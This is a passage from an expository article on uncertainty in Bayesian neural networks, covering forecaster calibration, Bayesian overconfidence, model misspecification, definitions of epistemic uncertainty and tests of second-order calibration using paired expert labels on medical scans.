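$$\Pi(p_k - \pi_k \to 0) = 1$$

This is because each forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome, so the difference between outcome and forecast has an expected value of zero, given everything known the evening before. By a version of the law of large numbers, the average of these differences tends to zero under $\Pi$.

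A coherent forecaster is thus certain of being calibrated in the long run. Dawid uses temperature forecasts to show how odd this is. Each evening the forecaster states a median for the next day's maximum temperature. Even if the maximum exceeds the stated median on 80 of the first 100 days, which has a probability of less than one in a billion under $\Pi$, the forecaster must still give a 50% chance to it exceeding the median on day 101.

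None of this makes a forecaster actually calibrated. Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, pointed out that a person who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and sure of none on even-numbered days is coherent too. Oakes (1985) constructed, for any given forecaster, a climate in which the forecasts are miscalibrated, so that the true chance of rain is, for example, 80% when the forecast is 30%. Actual calibration does follow if the model includes the true process and the prior doesn't exclude any region around it. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation of the statistical software Stan, gives a similar guarantee for simulations, which also assumes that the model is right. If one draws the parameters from the prior and the data from the model, 90% posterior intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

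Dawid wrote that his theorem shook his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. Forecasters are rarely well calibrated, yet $\Pi$ gives zero probability to miscalibration, which no realistic forecaster would rule out. Kadane was not troubled, because he thought it reasonable to expect that in the infinitely far future he would have learned everything there is to learn about forecasting the next day's rain. But he doubted that anyone could write down $\Pi$, since that requires anticipating every future discovery.

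The certainty depends on seeing the outcomes. A BNN that sorts scans often doesn't see them, and then its distribution allows for miscalibration. For example, if a model spreads a coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, evenly from 0 to 1 and never sees the results, every forecast stays at 50%, but the model gives equal probability to every long-run share of heads. Posterior spread therefore represents doubt about calibration, though only within the range of the members' predictions.

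### The charge of arrogance

In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), Belot (2013) used this kind of certainty to object to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. In his main example, someone sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence is periodic. Any finite string could begin either a periodic or a non-periodic sequence. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever digits have appeared so far, some continuation would bring the probability of "periodic" to at least 1/2 and another would bring it below 1/2.

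For any open-minded prior, an adversary can construct a sequence that keeps the model from ever settling on whether the sequence is periodic. The adversary follows a non-periodic sequence until the probability of "periodic" falls below 1/2, switches to a periodic continuation until it rises above 1/2 again, and repeats this forever. Belot proves that every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, even though it gives its own failure a probability of zero, and that open-minded priors fail on "typical" sequences. The sequences on which open-minded priors succeed form a meagre set in topology, which is small in roughly the way that the fractions are a small part of the number line.

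Belot objects that a Bayesian is forbidden to admit the possibility of failure. He does not object to failure itself, because the same adversary defeats any open-minded method, Bayesian or not. He makes the same point about calibration. If it snows on exactly those days when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, the forecasts are badly wrong on both the snowy days and the dry ones, yet every Bayesian forecaster gives zero probability to being miscalibrated in this way.

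The philosopher Adam Elga offered one reply in 2016. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues discuss it at length in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. Elga gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. The proof that failure has zero probability needs this rule. In his example, a coin lands heads 10% of the time in every finite stretch but 90% of the time in the limit, or the reverse, with equal probability. Someone who sees 10% heads will become sure that the limit is 90%, and will be wrong if the limit is 10%.

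Cisewski and colleagues reply that Elga's agent is less humble than it looks. The example works as though the coin were certain to change its behaviour eventually, but had zero probability of doing so by any particular toss. At every stage the agent is sure that the change still lies ahead, and so remains practically certain of reaching the truth. Cisewski and colleagues accept that other priors without countable additivity do allow for failure, but consider them unreasonable because no evidence could bring two people who hold such priors to agree. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) warns that an agent whose credences approach certainty in a false hypothesis cannot distinguish this from approaching certainty in a true one.

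Cisewski and colleagues argue against Belot that "typical" is the wrong standard. The sequences in which heads has a long-run frequency of 1/2 also form a meagre set, so an ordinary fair-coin model would count as arrogant. A prior that gave zero probability to every meagre set would have to give probability 1 to the frequency of heads swinging for ever between values near 0 and values near 1. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, respond that Belot never endorsed conditions this strong. That seems right, at least for the complaint about certainty, which depends only on whether failure is possible, not on how common it is.

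Cisewski and colleagues prefer agreement as the standard. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which events have zero probability, each is certain that shared evidence will bring their predictions together. This standard is too weak for neural networks. Two BNNs with the same architecture and different Gaussian priors satisfy the theorem's condition, but if the architecture excludes the truth, they can come to agree on an error.

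### Not knowing that one does not know

Economists have studied a deeper kind of ignorance, in which a possibility is missing from the description of the world. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a man who contracts to have a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway where he wants it. He doesn't know about the regulations, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. This violates negative introspection, the principle that someone who doesn't know something knows that they don't know it.

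The standard model has a set $\Omega$ of possible states of the world. In each state the agent considers some states possible, and the agent knows an event if it holds in all of them. $K(E)$ is the set of states in which the agent knows $E$. Negative introspection holds if the agent's information divides $\Omega$ into separate cells, and many economists hoped to model unawareness by dropping that division.

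Dekel and colleagues test the idea on a story about Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. A dog barks if a human intruder comes, and a cat howls if a strange dog comes. If Watson hears either, he draws the right conclusion. On a quiet night he doesn't realize that the silence rules out both, so he still considers all three cases possible (a human intruder, a strange dog, or neither). He does not know whether a human intruder came. He also does not know that he lacks this knowledge, because for all he can tell an intruder did come, in which case he would know it. He seems to be unaware of the possibility. But if unawareness means having no knowledge of an event at any level, the model implies that Watson is unaware of the intruder and yet aware of being unaware of the intruder, which Dekel and colleagues consider unreasonable.

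They go on to prove that the trouble is general. Let $U(E)$ be the states in which the agent is unaware of $E$. They require that:

1. an agent who is unaware of $E$ does not know $E$ and does not know that they do not know it;
2. nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific event;
3. an agent who is unaware of $E$ is also unaware of being unaware of $E$.

Suppose the agent is unaware of $E$. By condition 3, the agent is also unaware of $U(E)$, so by condition 1, the agent does not know that they do not know $U(E)$. But by condition 2, "the agent does not know $U(E)$" is true in every state, so it is the event $\Omega$. The agent therefore does not know $\Omega$. If agents always know what is true in every state, this is a contradiction, so no agent can be unaware of any event.

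Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, object that the proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state, including states that represent no real situation and only describe what the agent considers possible. If the conditions hold only in the real states, a model with three states already allows unawareness. Fritz and Lederman also prove another impossibility result, which needs its conditions only in real states. It assumes that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of A. This is doubtful if being unaware of something means failing to attend to it. They distinguish this from lacking the concepts to think of it, and in that sense the assumption is harder to reject, because it is hard to see how someone could conceive of a tumour together with a fracture but be unable to conceive of a tumour. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*,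 avoid the problem by using a more general kind of state space.

The limitation of a BNN that labels X-rays only "cast" or "no cast" is more like lacking a concept than like inattention, because its model contains no event "bone tumour" that could have even a low probability. If a shift brings in tumour scans, the members' predictions can still differ only on whether the patient needs a cast. The theorem is about knowledge rather than probability, so it doesn't automatically apply here. But if "knows" is read as "gives probability 1", the assumption about $\Omega$ holds by definition, since the whole space always has probability 1.

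### A straight line fitted to a curve

A model can also contain the right kind of events and still exclude the true relation between input and label. This is misspecification, and a small regression problem shows its effect on posterior spread. The truth is $y = x^2$. The model is $y = \theta x$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior on $\theta$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The training data are 300 points spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, for which $\sum x_i^2 \approx 100$ and $\sum x_i y_i = \sum x_i^3 \approx 75$. The posterior is then Gaussian, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ given by

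$$\frac{1}{s^2} = 1 + \frac{\sum x_i^2}{0.1^2} \approx 10{,}001, \qquad m = s^2\,\frac{\sum x_i y_i}{0.1^2} \approx \frac{7{,}500}{10{,}001} \approx 0.75$$

So $\theta$ is about 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The model's mean function at an input $x$ is $0.75x$, with a posterior standard deviation of $0.01|x|$:

| Input $x$ | Truth | Model's mean | Posterior standard deviation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
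| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.25 | 0.03 | 6.75 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.375 | 0.005 | 0.625 |

At $x = 3$ the model predicts 2.25 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the true value is 225 standard deviations away. The spread triples between $x = 1$ and $x = 3$, but the error grows 27-fold. The model would still do well on a test that only ranks inputs by spread, because its spread is larger at 3 than at any training input. At $x = -0.5$, also outside the training range, even the ranking fails, because the spread is no larger than at 0.5 although the error is five times as large.

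More data would not help. With 30,000 points, the posterior mean of $\theta$ would still be 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.001. A prior centred on 5 would give a mean of 0.7504, which is nearly the same wrong answer. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves in general that the posterior settles near the point in the prior's support with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. With Gaussian noise of fixed width, that point is the slope with the smallest average squared error, $\mathbb{E}[x^3]/\mathbb{E}[x^2] = (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75$.

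That slope depends on where the inputs lie. For inputs spread evenly from 0 to 3, it is 2.25, which is 150 posterior standard deviations from 0.75. Unlike a correct model, a misspecified one needs new parameter values under covariate shift, and its posterior does not show this.

Adding a term $\theta_2 x^2$ with the same prior lets the model represent the true function. The prediction at $x = 3$ becomes 8.98 with a standard deviation of 0.35. The larger model is right, but its standard deviation is more than ten times that of the straight-line model, because it includes curves that look alike between 0 and 1 and separate beyond that range. The straight-line model had a small spread at $x = 3$ because it excluded those curves. A neural network can fit curves, so it need not make the same mistake between 0 and 1, but beyond 1 its spread depends largely on the prior over weights.

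Misspecification can also give the posterior the wrong width around the best-fitting parameter. A 95% credible set contains 95% of the posterior probability. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains that in a correct and well-behaved model, the posterior variance for large samples equals the variance of the estimate across datasets, so the set contains the true value about 95% of the time. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) reports a 2012 proof by Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart that the posterior of a misspecified model still approaches a Gaussian around the best-fitting value, but the two variances no longer match, and the actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

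Suppose the true relation is a straight line, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, not the 0.1 that the model assumes. With the same 300 inputs, the posterior standard deviation of the slope is still 0.01, but the slope estimate has a standard deviation of 0.03 across datasets. The 95% interval then contains the true slope only about 49% of the time. If the noise had a standard deviation of 1, the interval would contain the true slope about 16% of the time.

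Several methods try to correct the width of credible sets. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls a credible set well calibrated if it contains the best-fitting value as often as its stated probability implies. In the curve example, a set could meet this definition and still put the prediction at $x = 3$ near 2.25. Posterior spread, and therefore the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, does not include bias from the model's form.

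These theorems usually assume a single best parameter value, so they do not cover whole neural networks without further work. A network has many equivalent weight settings, because swapping two hidden units does not change its output. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, removes the usual smoothness assumptions for models whose log-likelihood is concave in the parameters. A deep network does not meet this condition, but the last layer of an ordinary classifier does if the other layers are fixed. The result could therefore apply to methods that are Bayesian only in the last layer.

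### Checking the model from outside

Many Bayesians would say that a model's users should look for such failures themselves rather than expect the posterior to detect them. Dawid came close to this view. He noted that his dilemma is harmless for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program fitted to one set of patients and applied to others. Its users apply it tentatively, and they change or discard it if its predictions conflict with reality. He thought people should treat their own probabilities the same way, and cited George Box's view that scientists work through a series of Bayesian models, testing each against data and replacing it when it fails.

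Such a check is easy for the straight line: one compares the data the fitted model would produce with the real data. For the 75 training points above 0.75, the model predicts an average label of 0.66 with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The actual average is 0.77, about eight standard deviations higher. The overall size of the errors is much weaker evidence of the problem, because the model's typical error over all 300 points is 0.11, close to the assumed noise of 0.1. Dawid makes a similar point about the independent-toss model. Its forecasts can match the overall frequency of heads even when the tosses depend on one another, but they will fail on the tosses that follow a head. Checking those tosses would expose the error on the alternating machine almost at once.

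Checking is a problem for anyone who wants a complete Bayesian theory of rationality, because replacing $\Pi$ after an improbable event is not an application of Bayes' rule. Dawid calls it intrinsically incoherent. Kadane asked which finite series of events should persuade a forecaster of miscalibration, given that no finite series determines a limit. Dawid answered that the forecaster should choose the event in advance and distrust $\Pi$ if it happens despite a probability near zero. He admitted that he could see no clear principles for the details, and no guarantee that the replacement would do better. The developers of a BNN can accept these limits because they don't have to adopt its probabilities as their own and are free to recalibrate its outputs on new labelled cases.

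A harder limit is that a check can reveal only errors that show up in the available data. Suppose the truth were $y = 0.75x$ up to $x = 1$ and $y = x^2 - 0.25$ beyond it, with noise of 0.1 throughout. The straight-line model would then pass every check on the training data but still predict 2.25 at $x = 3$, where the true value is 8.75. Detecting this error requires labels for inputs above 1. Without them, one can still see that 3 lies outside the training interval from 0 to 1, but the regression model can't be used to judge how unusual that input is, because it describes only the distribution of labels given inputs. Scans have no such interval, and deciding whether an image lies outside the training data is itself a difficult problem.

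## Is this uncertainty the part that more data would remove?

Most researchers would say yes, because that is how they define epistemic uncertainty. Young's June 2026 preprint, *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, quotes the best-known version of this definition, in which Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal (2017) called it "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Young notes that the standard survey, Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), uses the same criterion. But researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the members' average entropy. That formula uses only present predictions, so what it measures could differ from the uncertainty that more data would remove.

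The definition can only work for uncertainty about predictions, because more data need not determine the weights. In *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Rügamer (2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose one unit has an input weight and an output weight of 2, so it contributes $4x$ for positive $x$, and a spare unit has weights of zero. If all four weights were $\sqrt{2}$ instead, each unit would contribute $2x$ and the network would compute the same function. The squared weights add up to 8 in both cases, so a Gaussian prior gives both the same density. Rügamer proves that the posterior stays spread over all such ways of dividing the function between units, even with unlimited data.

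He also trained networks with exactly as many hidden units as the function that generated the data. With more data, their predictions converged on that function, but the variance of the weights stayed constant, because swapping hidden units changes the weights but not the function. This matters for methods that use the weights directly, such as those that protect important weights while a network learns a new task. It does not affect posterior spread, which measures how much predictions differ.

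### A forecast of what data would remove

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) show in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that mutual information is the model's own estimate of how much the entropy of its prediction would fall with unlimited data, provided that the data would eventually single out one setting of the parameters.

Mutual information can be a rough estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. If a model of a coin treats every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its prediction for the next toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. Unlimited tosses would remove none of that 1 bit if the coin is fair and all of it if the coin has two heads. The 0.28 bits is an average over the model's whole distribution, so it may be far off for a particular coin.

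Bickford Smith and colleagues found large errors of this kind with few observations, even in simple models with exact inference that would eventually recover the true process. They also point to earlier experiments in which assuming that data would remove all the uncertainty would have been more accurate. Yet in active learning, choosing examples by mutual information works better than choosing them by total entropy. Their explanation is that active learning depends on what the next label would teach the model about its parameters, which mutual information tracked more closely in their simulations, though they do not claim that this holds in general.

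Wimmer and colleagues question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. A learner with no data should have the highest possible total and epistemic uncertainty. If both have the same maximum, subtracting epistemic from total uncertainty gives an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, however noisy the labels are. They conclude that this difference is at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

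The usual measures don't even behave like this lower bound, which should rise towards the true value as data accumulate. Wimmer and colleagues trained deep ensembles and Laplace approximations on between 1% and 100% of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The amount of data doesn't change how ambiguous the images are, but in three of the four cases the aleatoric estimate started high and fell. More data therefore removed some of the uncertainty that this estimate treats as irreducible.

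### A question the training data never answer

Young's construction drops the assumption that data eventually identify one hypothesis. The input $X$ is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit $J$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Labels at $X=0$ are fair coin flips regardless of $J$, while labels at $X=1$ always equal $J$. All training inputs are at $X=0$, and the model must predict a label at $X=1$.

The training data contain no information about $J$, so the posterior still gives each value a probability of one half. At $X=1$, the label is certainly 0 if $J=0$ and certainly 1 if $J=1$. The averaged prediction is 50%, with an entropy of $\log 2$ (1 bit), while each hypothesis alone has zero entropy, so the mutual information is $\log 2$. A million more examples at $X=0$ would not change it, but a single label at $X=1$ would reveal $J$ and reduce it to zero.

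Suppose a faint line near the end of a bone appears only in children, and a classifier trained on adult scans assumes that the line either always marks a fracture or is always part of normal growth. The classifier could learn which is right from one labelled scan of a child that shows the line, but not from any number of adult scans.

In the version with 10% label noise, the probability of label 1 at $X=1$ is 0.1 if $J=0$ and 0.9 if $J=1$. With $h$ for the entropy of a single yes-or-no outcome, the measure is

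$$\log 2 - h(0.1) \approx 0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368 \text{ nats}$$

This uncertainty is 0.53 bits, the same as for an ensemble split evenly between predicted probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Training data at $X=0$ never change it, but one label at $X=1$ lowers it to about 0.21 bits, and Young proves that it shrinks exponentially with further labels there.

In the noiseless version, the definition and the measure contradict each other. The measure classifies all the uncertainty as epistemic, but more training data cannot remove it, so under the definition it would have to be aleatoric, even though one observation from elsewhere eliminates it.

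The contradiction is exact only if no training input ever falls at $X=1$. With any positive share of such inputs, the measure eventually goes to zero, as the definition requires, but this can take a very large number of examples. If one training input in 10,000 lies at $X=1$, the measure still averages about 0.35 nats in the noisy version after 1,000 examples, and Young's bound guarantees less than 0.02 nats only after about 100,000.

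### Reducible by which data?

An obvious reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts that most practitioners would say this if asked. But then nobody can call uncertainty reducible without saying which data one could collect, so he divides predictive uncertainty into three parts:

- **Aleatoric uncertainty** would remain even if one knew $J$.
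- **Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty** would disappear with more data from the training distribution.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty** would disappear only with data collected in another way, such as labels at $X=1$.

Bickford Smith and colleagues had already made much the same point, arguing that the amount of reducible uncertainty depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for gathering data. The policy stops mattering if the model is correct, the Bayesian updating is exact and the inputs cover the whole input space. In Young's example, the inputs do not cover the whole space. The straight line fitted to a curve is an incorrect model, which is why its best slope depended on where the inputs lay. Young adds a proof, using an example simple enough to check by hand, that the usual definition and the usual measure cannot both be right.

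He argues that researchers still use the narrow reading of "more data" in practice, whatever they say they mean. They validate uncertainty estimates by showing that the estimates shrink as the training set grows, and at least one popular method builds this decline into its formula. He also criticises active-learning systems that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. That criticism doesn't apply to every such system. In his example, mutual information is $\log 2$ at $X=1$ and zero at $X=0$, so a system that can request a label at either input would immediately choose $X=1$. It would fail only if it couldn't request a label there.

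His objection to the validation method is stronger, because more data can increase mutual information. Suppose $J$ and the label are independent fair bits. Knowing $J$ would not help predict the label, so the mutual information is zero. A sensor then reports whether the two match. Each value of the label still has a probability of 50%, but knowing $J$ would now determine the label, so the mutual information rises to $\log 2$. The sensor's report has turned aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty without improving the prediction.

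Ordinary training data can have a milder effect of the same kind. Young simulated two hypotheses about a function that were identical for inputs between −3 and 3 but differed in how strongly the function varied outside that range. As the number of training points inside the range increased from 2 to 32, the average mutual information at an input of 4 rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. An estimator that correctly measured this rise would fail a test that requires epistemic uncertainty to decrease with more data.

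### What disagreement in an ensemble measures

These values come from exact posteriors, but practitioners often use the disagreement in a deep ensemble instead. Young proves that this disagreement can vanish while the true mutual information stays positive. His theorem assumes that a single prediction rule has the lowest expected log loss, that the network can represent it, and that long enough training reaches it from any random start. Every member of the ensemble then learns the same rule, so their disagreement vanishes. These assumptions suit networks that train on many small problems and learn to turn a whole dataset into a prediction.

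In the noisy example, the best rule is to answer 50% at $X=1$, but exact posterior samples would be split between 10% and 90%. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on a stream of such problems, each with a dataset of 12 coin flips. The ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value was 0.368 throughout. The theorem applies when each member has already learned to average over the hypotheses. It does not apply to an exact BNN, because its members represent different hypotheses.

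A deep ensemble trained on a single dataset is closer to the case in Young's other theorem, which concerns linear models with more weights than training examples. The theorem assumes noise-free labels, training by gradient descent until the fit is perfect, and starting weights drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$. For example, suppose each ensemble member predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and the only training example has inputs (1, 0) and label 1. Training moves $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at its random starting value. At the input (1, 1), the members predict $1 + w_2$, so the variance of their predictions is $\alpha^2$.

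In general, the ensemble's variance at an input $x$ is $\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$, where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions absent from the training inputs. A Bayesian whose prior on each weight has standard deviation $\tau$ would get $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. The ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, which can be arbitrarily large or small. In simulations with 60 weights and 20 examples, the variance of 256-member ensembles matched $\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$ with a median error of 1.9%.

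The ensemble would still rank inputs by uncertainty exactly as the Bayesian does, because the two variances differ by the same factor at every input. Only the amount of uncertainty would be wrong, and the Bayesian amount itself depends on the designer's choice of $\tau$. Young suggests that practical ensembles fall between his two cases, but he has no theorem for them.

### Errors that all members share

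Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position: Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Methods Are Fundamentally Incomplete*, start from the distance between prediction and truth and ask how much of it the usual estimates include. They divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources, which call for different remedies:

| Source | How it arises | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No setting of the weights gives the true relation | A more flexible model |
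| Estimation bias | Limited data and regularisation pull predictions away from the best the model could do | More data or weaker regularisation |
| Data uncertainty | Another training sample would give another network | More data |
| Procedural uncertainty | Another random start or order of examples would give another network | Averaging more networks |
| Distributional uncertainty | The network meets a different distribution in use | Data from that distribution |

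Regularisation means any technique that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, including a prior on the weights. The term "procedural" comes from *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023).

For regression without a shift, the sources correspond to the parts of the expected squared error. Let $f(x)$ be the true average label, $\sigma^2(x)$ the noise variance, $\hat f(x)$ a trained network's prediction, and $\bar f(x)$ the average prediction over all training samples $D$ and random starts $\gamma$. Then

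$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f)^2\big] = \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{(f-\bar f)^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma(\hat f)\big]}_{\text{procedural}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma[\hat f]\big)}_{\text{data}}$$

The bias term combines approximation error and estimation bias. Methods that look only at how members differ cannot detect it, because the members share it. Jiménez and colleagues add that this bias gets counted as noise. Many regression networks predict both an average and a noise variance, and they learn the variance from the gaps between their predicted averages and the labels. Those gaps include the network's own error. Suppose the true average is 1, the true noise variance is 0.04 and every member predicts an average of 0.6. The estimated noise variance will be 0.04 + 0.4² = 0.20, five times the true value,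 and the estimated epistemic uncertainty will be zero.

They tested this on a curve that oscillates rapidly where there is almost no noise and is smooth where there is a lot. In the oscillating region, a deep ensemble missed the curve, reported too much noise and gave low epistemic uncertainty. To measure the full variance, they drew 20 new training sets and trained 10 networks on each. Averaged over test inputs, this reference variance and the epistemic variance that each method reported were:

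| Method | 100 training points | 500 training points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 |
| HMC | 2.131 | 0.378 |

The deep ensemble underestimates epistemic variance because its members are trained on the same dataset and differ only in their random initialization. Even the reference leaves out bias. With 500 data points, the ensemble's average bias was 0.10, which implies a mean squared bias of at least 0.01, more than twice its estimated epistemic variance.

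Jiménez and colleagues write that all methods fall below the reference, but in their results the Laplace approximation and HMC are far above it, and so is variational inference with 100 points. They say the Bayesian values are high because the methods failed to learn the curve. That is plausible for HMC, whose noise estimates with 100 points were off by 7.9 on average, even though the true standard deviation of the noise never exceeds 1. The reference is also an odd target for a BNN because it describes how predictions would vary across datasets, whereas a posterior depends on the one dataset observed. The two need to match only when the sample is large and the model is correct.

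The gap was smaller when networks predicted the logarithm of trip duration for 1.2 million New York taxi trips. Jiménez and colleagues divided the trips into 100 separate subsets and trained five networks on each. The reference variance was about 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural, and a deep ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave 0.0083. Its average noise estimate differed by only 0.0004 from that of networks trained on all the trips, out of a total of about 0.12. The gap was wider where the predictions were most biased. Any bias that persists with all the data would affect both noise estimates, so it would not show up in this comparison.

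They recommend checking for bias separately, with held-out labels or expert knowledge, and treating reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty. Treating it this way suits deep ensembles, but the figures they report for HMC and the Laplace approximation show that it is not safe for every method.

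## How can a claim of second-order uncertainty be tested?

Nobody observes the true label probability of a scan, and ordinary calibration cannot tell a group of ambiguous scans from an even mixture of clear positives and clear negatives. Each scan comes with a single label, and in both situations the labels look like flips of a fair coin. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that if the classifier treats these scans alike, collecting more scans with one label each cannot show which situation holds.

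One way around this is to assume something about the true relation between scans and labels, as a Bayesian prior does. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) show in *Experts Don't Cheat* what can happen when the assumption is false. They generated yes-or-no labels for inputs on a line, using a probability with both slow and rapid variation. They then trained an ensemble and a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model with a prior directly on functions, on many examples. For inputs near zero, both models gave wrong probabilities with little uncertainty.

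### Two labels for the same case

Suppose two doctors read every scan independently, and each writes 1 for a cast or 0 for none. If all the scans are ambiguous, the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 occur equally often. If all the scans are clear, the doctors always agree, so only 00 and 11 occur. Ten scans are nearly enough to tell these situations apart, since the chance that the doctors agree on all ten ambiguous scans is 1 in 1,024.

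Pairs also measure everything in between. Let $\theta$ be the true probability of a 1 for a scan drawn at random from the group. The chance that both doctors write 1 is the average of $\theta^2$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = P(11) - P(1)^2$$

The chance that they disagree is the average of $2\theta(1-\theta)$, which is twice the aleatoric part of the variance.

| True label probabilities in the group | Both write 1 | Both write 0 | They disagree | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
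|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.9 | 41% | 41% | 18% | 0.09 | 0.16 |

With 400 pairs, the observed share of disagreements is usually within 5 percentage points of the true share, so the estimate of the aleatoric part is usually within about 0.025 of its true value.

Johnson and colleagues, who proposed pairs for this purpose, train a network to predict both labels. They then compare its prediction for one label with its prediction for the same label after it has received the other, which they call cheating. A network that already has the right probability gains nothing by cheating, because the two labels are independent given the scan. For a label $y$, the estimated variance is

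$$V(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\,\big[\,p(y \mid y, x) - p(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

where $p(y \mid y, x)$ is the prediction for $y$ when the other label is also $y$. If the network gives "cast" a probability of 50%, and one vote for a cast raises this to 82%, the variance is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16.

Once the network is in use, we don't need a real second label, because we can feed it $y$ as though a doctor had written it. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the predicted pairs are calibrated in the ordinary sense, $V$ is the average squared distance between the predicted and the true probability, over all inputs with the same predictions. They assume nothing about how labels depend on inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, a variance of 0.01 then means that the true probability differs from the predicted one by 0.2 or more for at most a quarter of those inputs.

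The second label must be an independent draw. Suppose every scan is ambiguous, with a 0.5 chance of being labelled 1, but the second doctor copies the first 40% of the time. Both then write 1 with probability 0.5 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35, and the formula gives a variance of 0.10 when the true value is 0. Some labels cannot be drawn twice. Ahdritz and colleagues note that a health outcome happens only once per patient. Comparing two doctors' opinions of a scan tests predictions of what doctors will say, so an error that all doctors share would count as the truth.

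### Matching the whole distribution

Pairs determine only the mean and the variance of the label probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to the entire distribution. Let $f(x)$ be the distribution over label probabilities that a model reports for input $x$, let $[x]$ be the set of all inputs with the same report, and let $f^*(x')$ be the true label probabilities of an input $x'$. The model is higher-order calibrated if, for every $x$,

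$$f(x) = \text{the distribution of } f^*(x') \text{ when } x' \text{ is a random input from } [x]$$

They prove that the usual split of the uncertainty is then correct on average. For the aleatoric part,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim f(x)}[H(p)] = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim [x]}\big[H(f^*(x'))\big]$$

The left side is the model's estimate, and the right side is the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the inputs that receive that report. The epistemic part equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true label probabilities from their mean. The proof is that both sides average the same function over the same distribution.

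The definition refers only to a model's outputs, so a BNN with a wrong prior could still satisfy it. A useless model would also be higher-order calibrated if it ignored the scan and gave every patient the same output, the distribution of label probabilities across all patients. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense comes entirely from the model's failure to distinguish between inputs that have different label probabilities.

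Testing the definition directly would require the true label probabilities, so Ahdritz and colleagues instead use $k$ independent labels per input, called a $k$-snapshot. A model is $k$-th-order calibrated if, within each group of inputs that receive the same prediction, its predicted distribution of snapshots matches the observed one. Ordinary calibration is the case $k = 1$, and Johnson and colleagues studied $k = 2$. As $k$ grows, the share of each label in a snapshot approaches that label's probability. If there are two possible labels and the model is perfectly $k$-th-order calibrated, the reported probabilities can be matched to the true ones with an average gap of at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. This bound is about 0.35 for $k = 2$ and 0.05 for $k = 100$.

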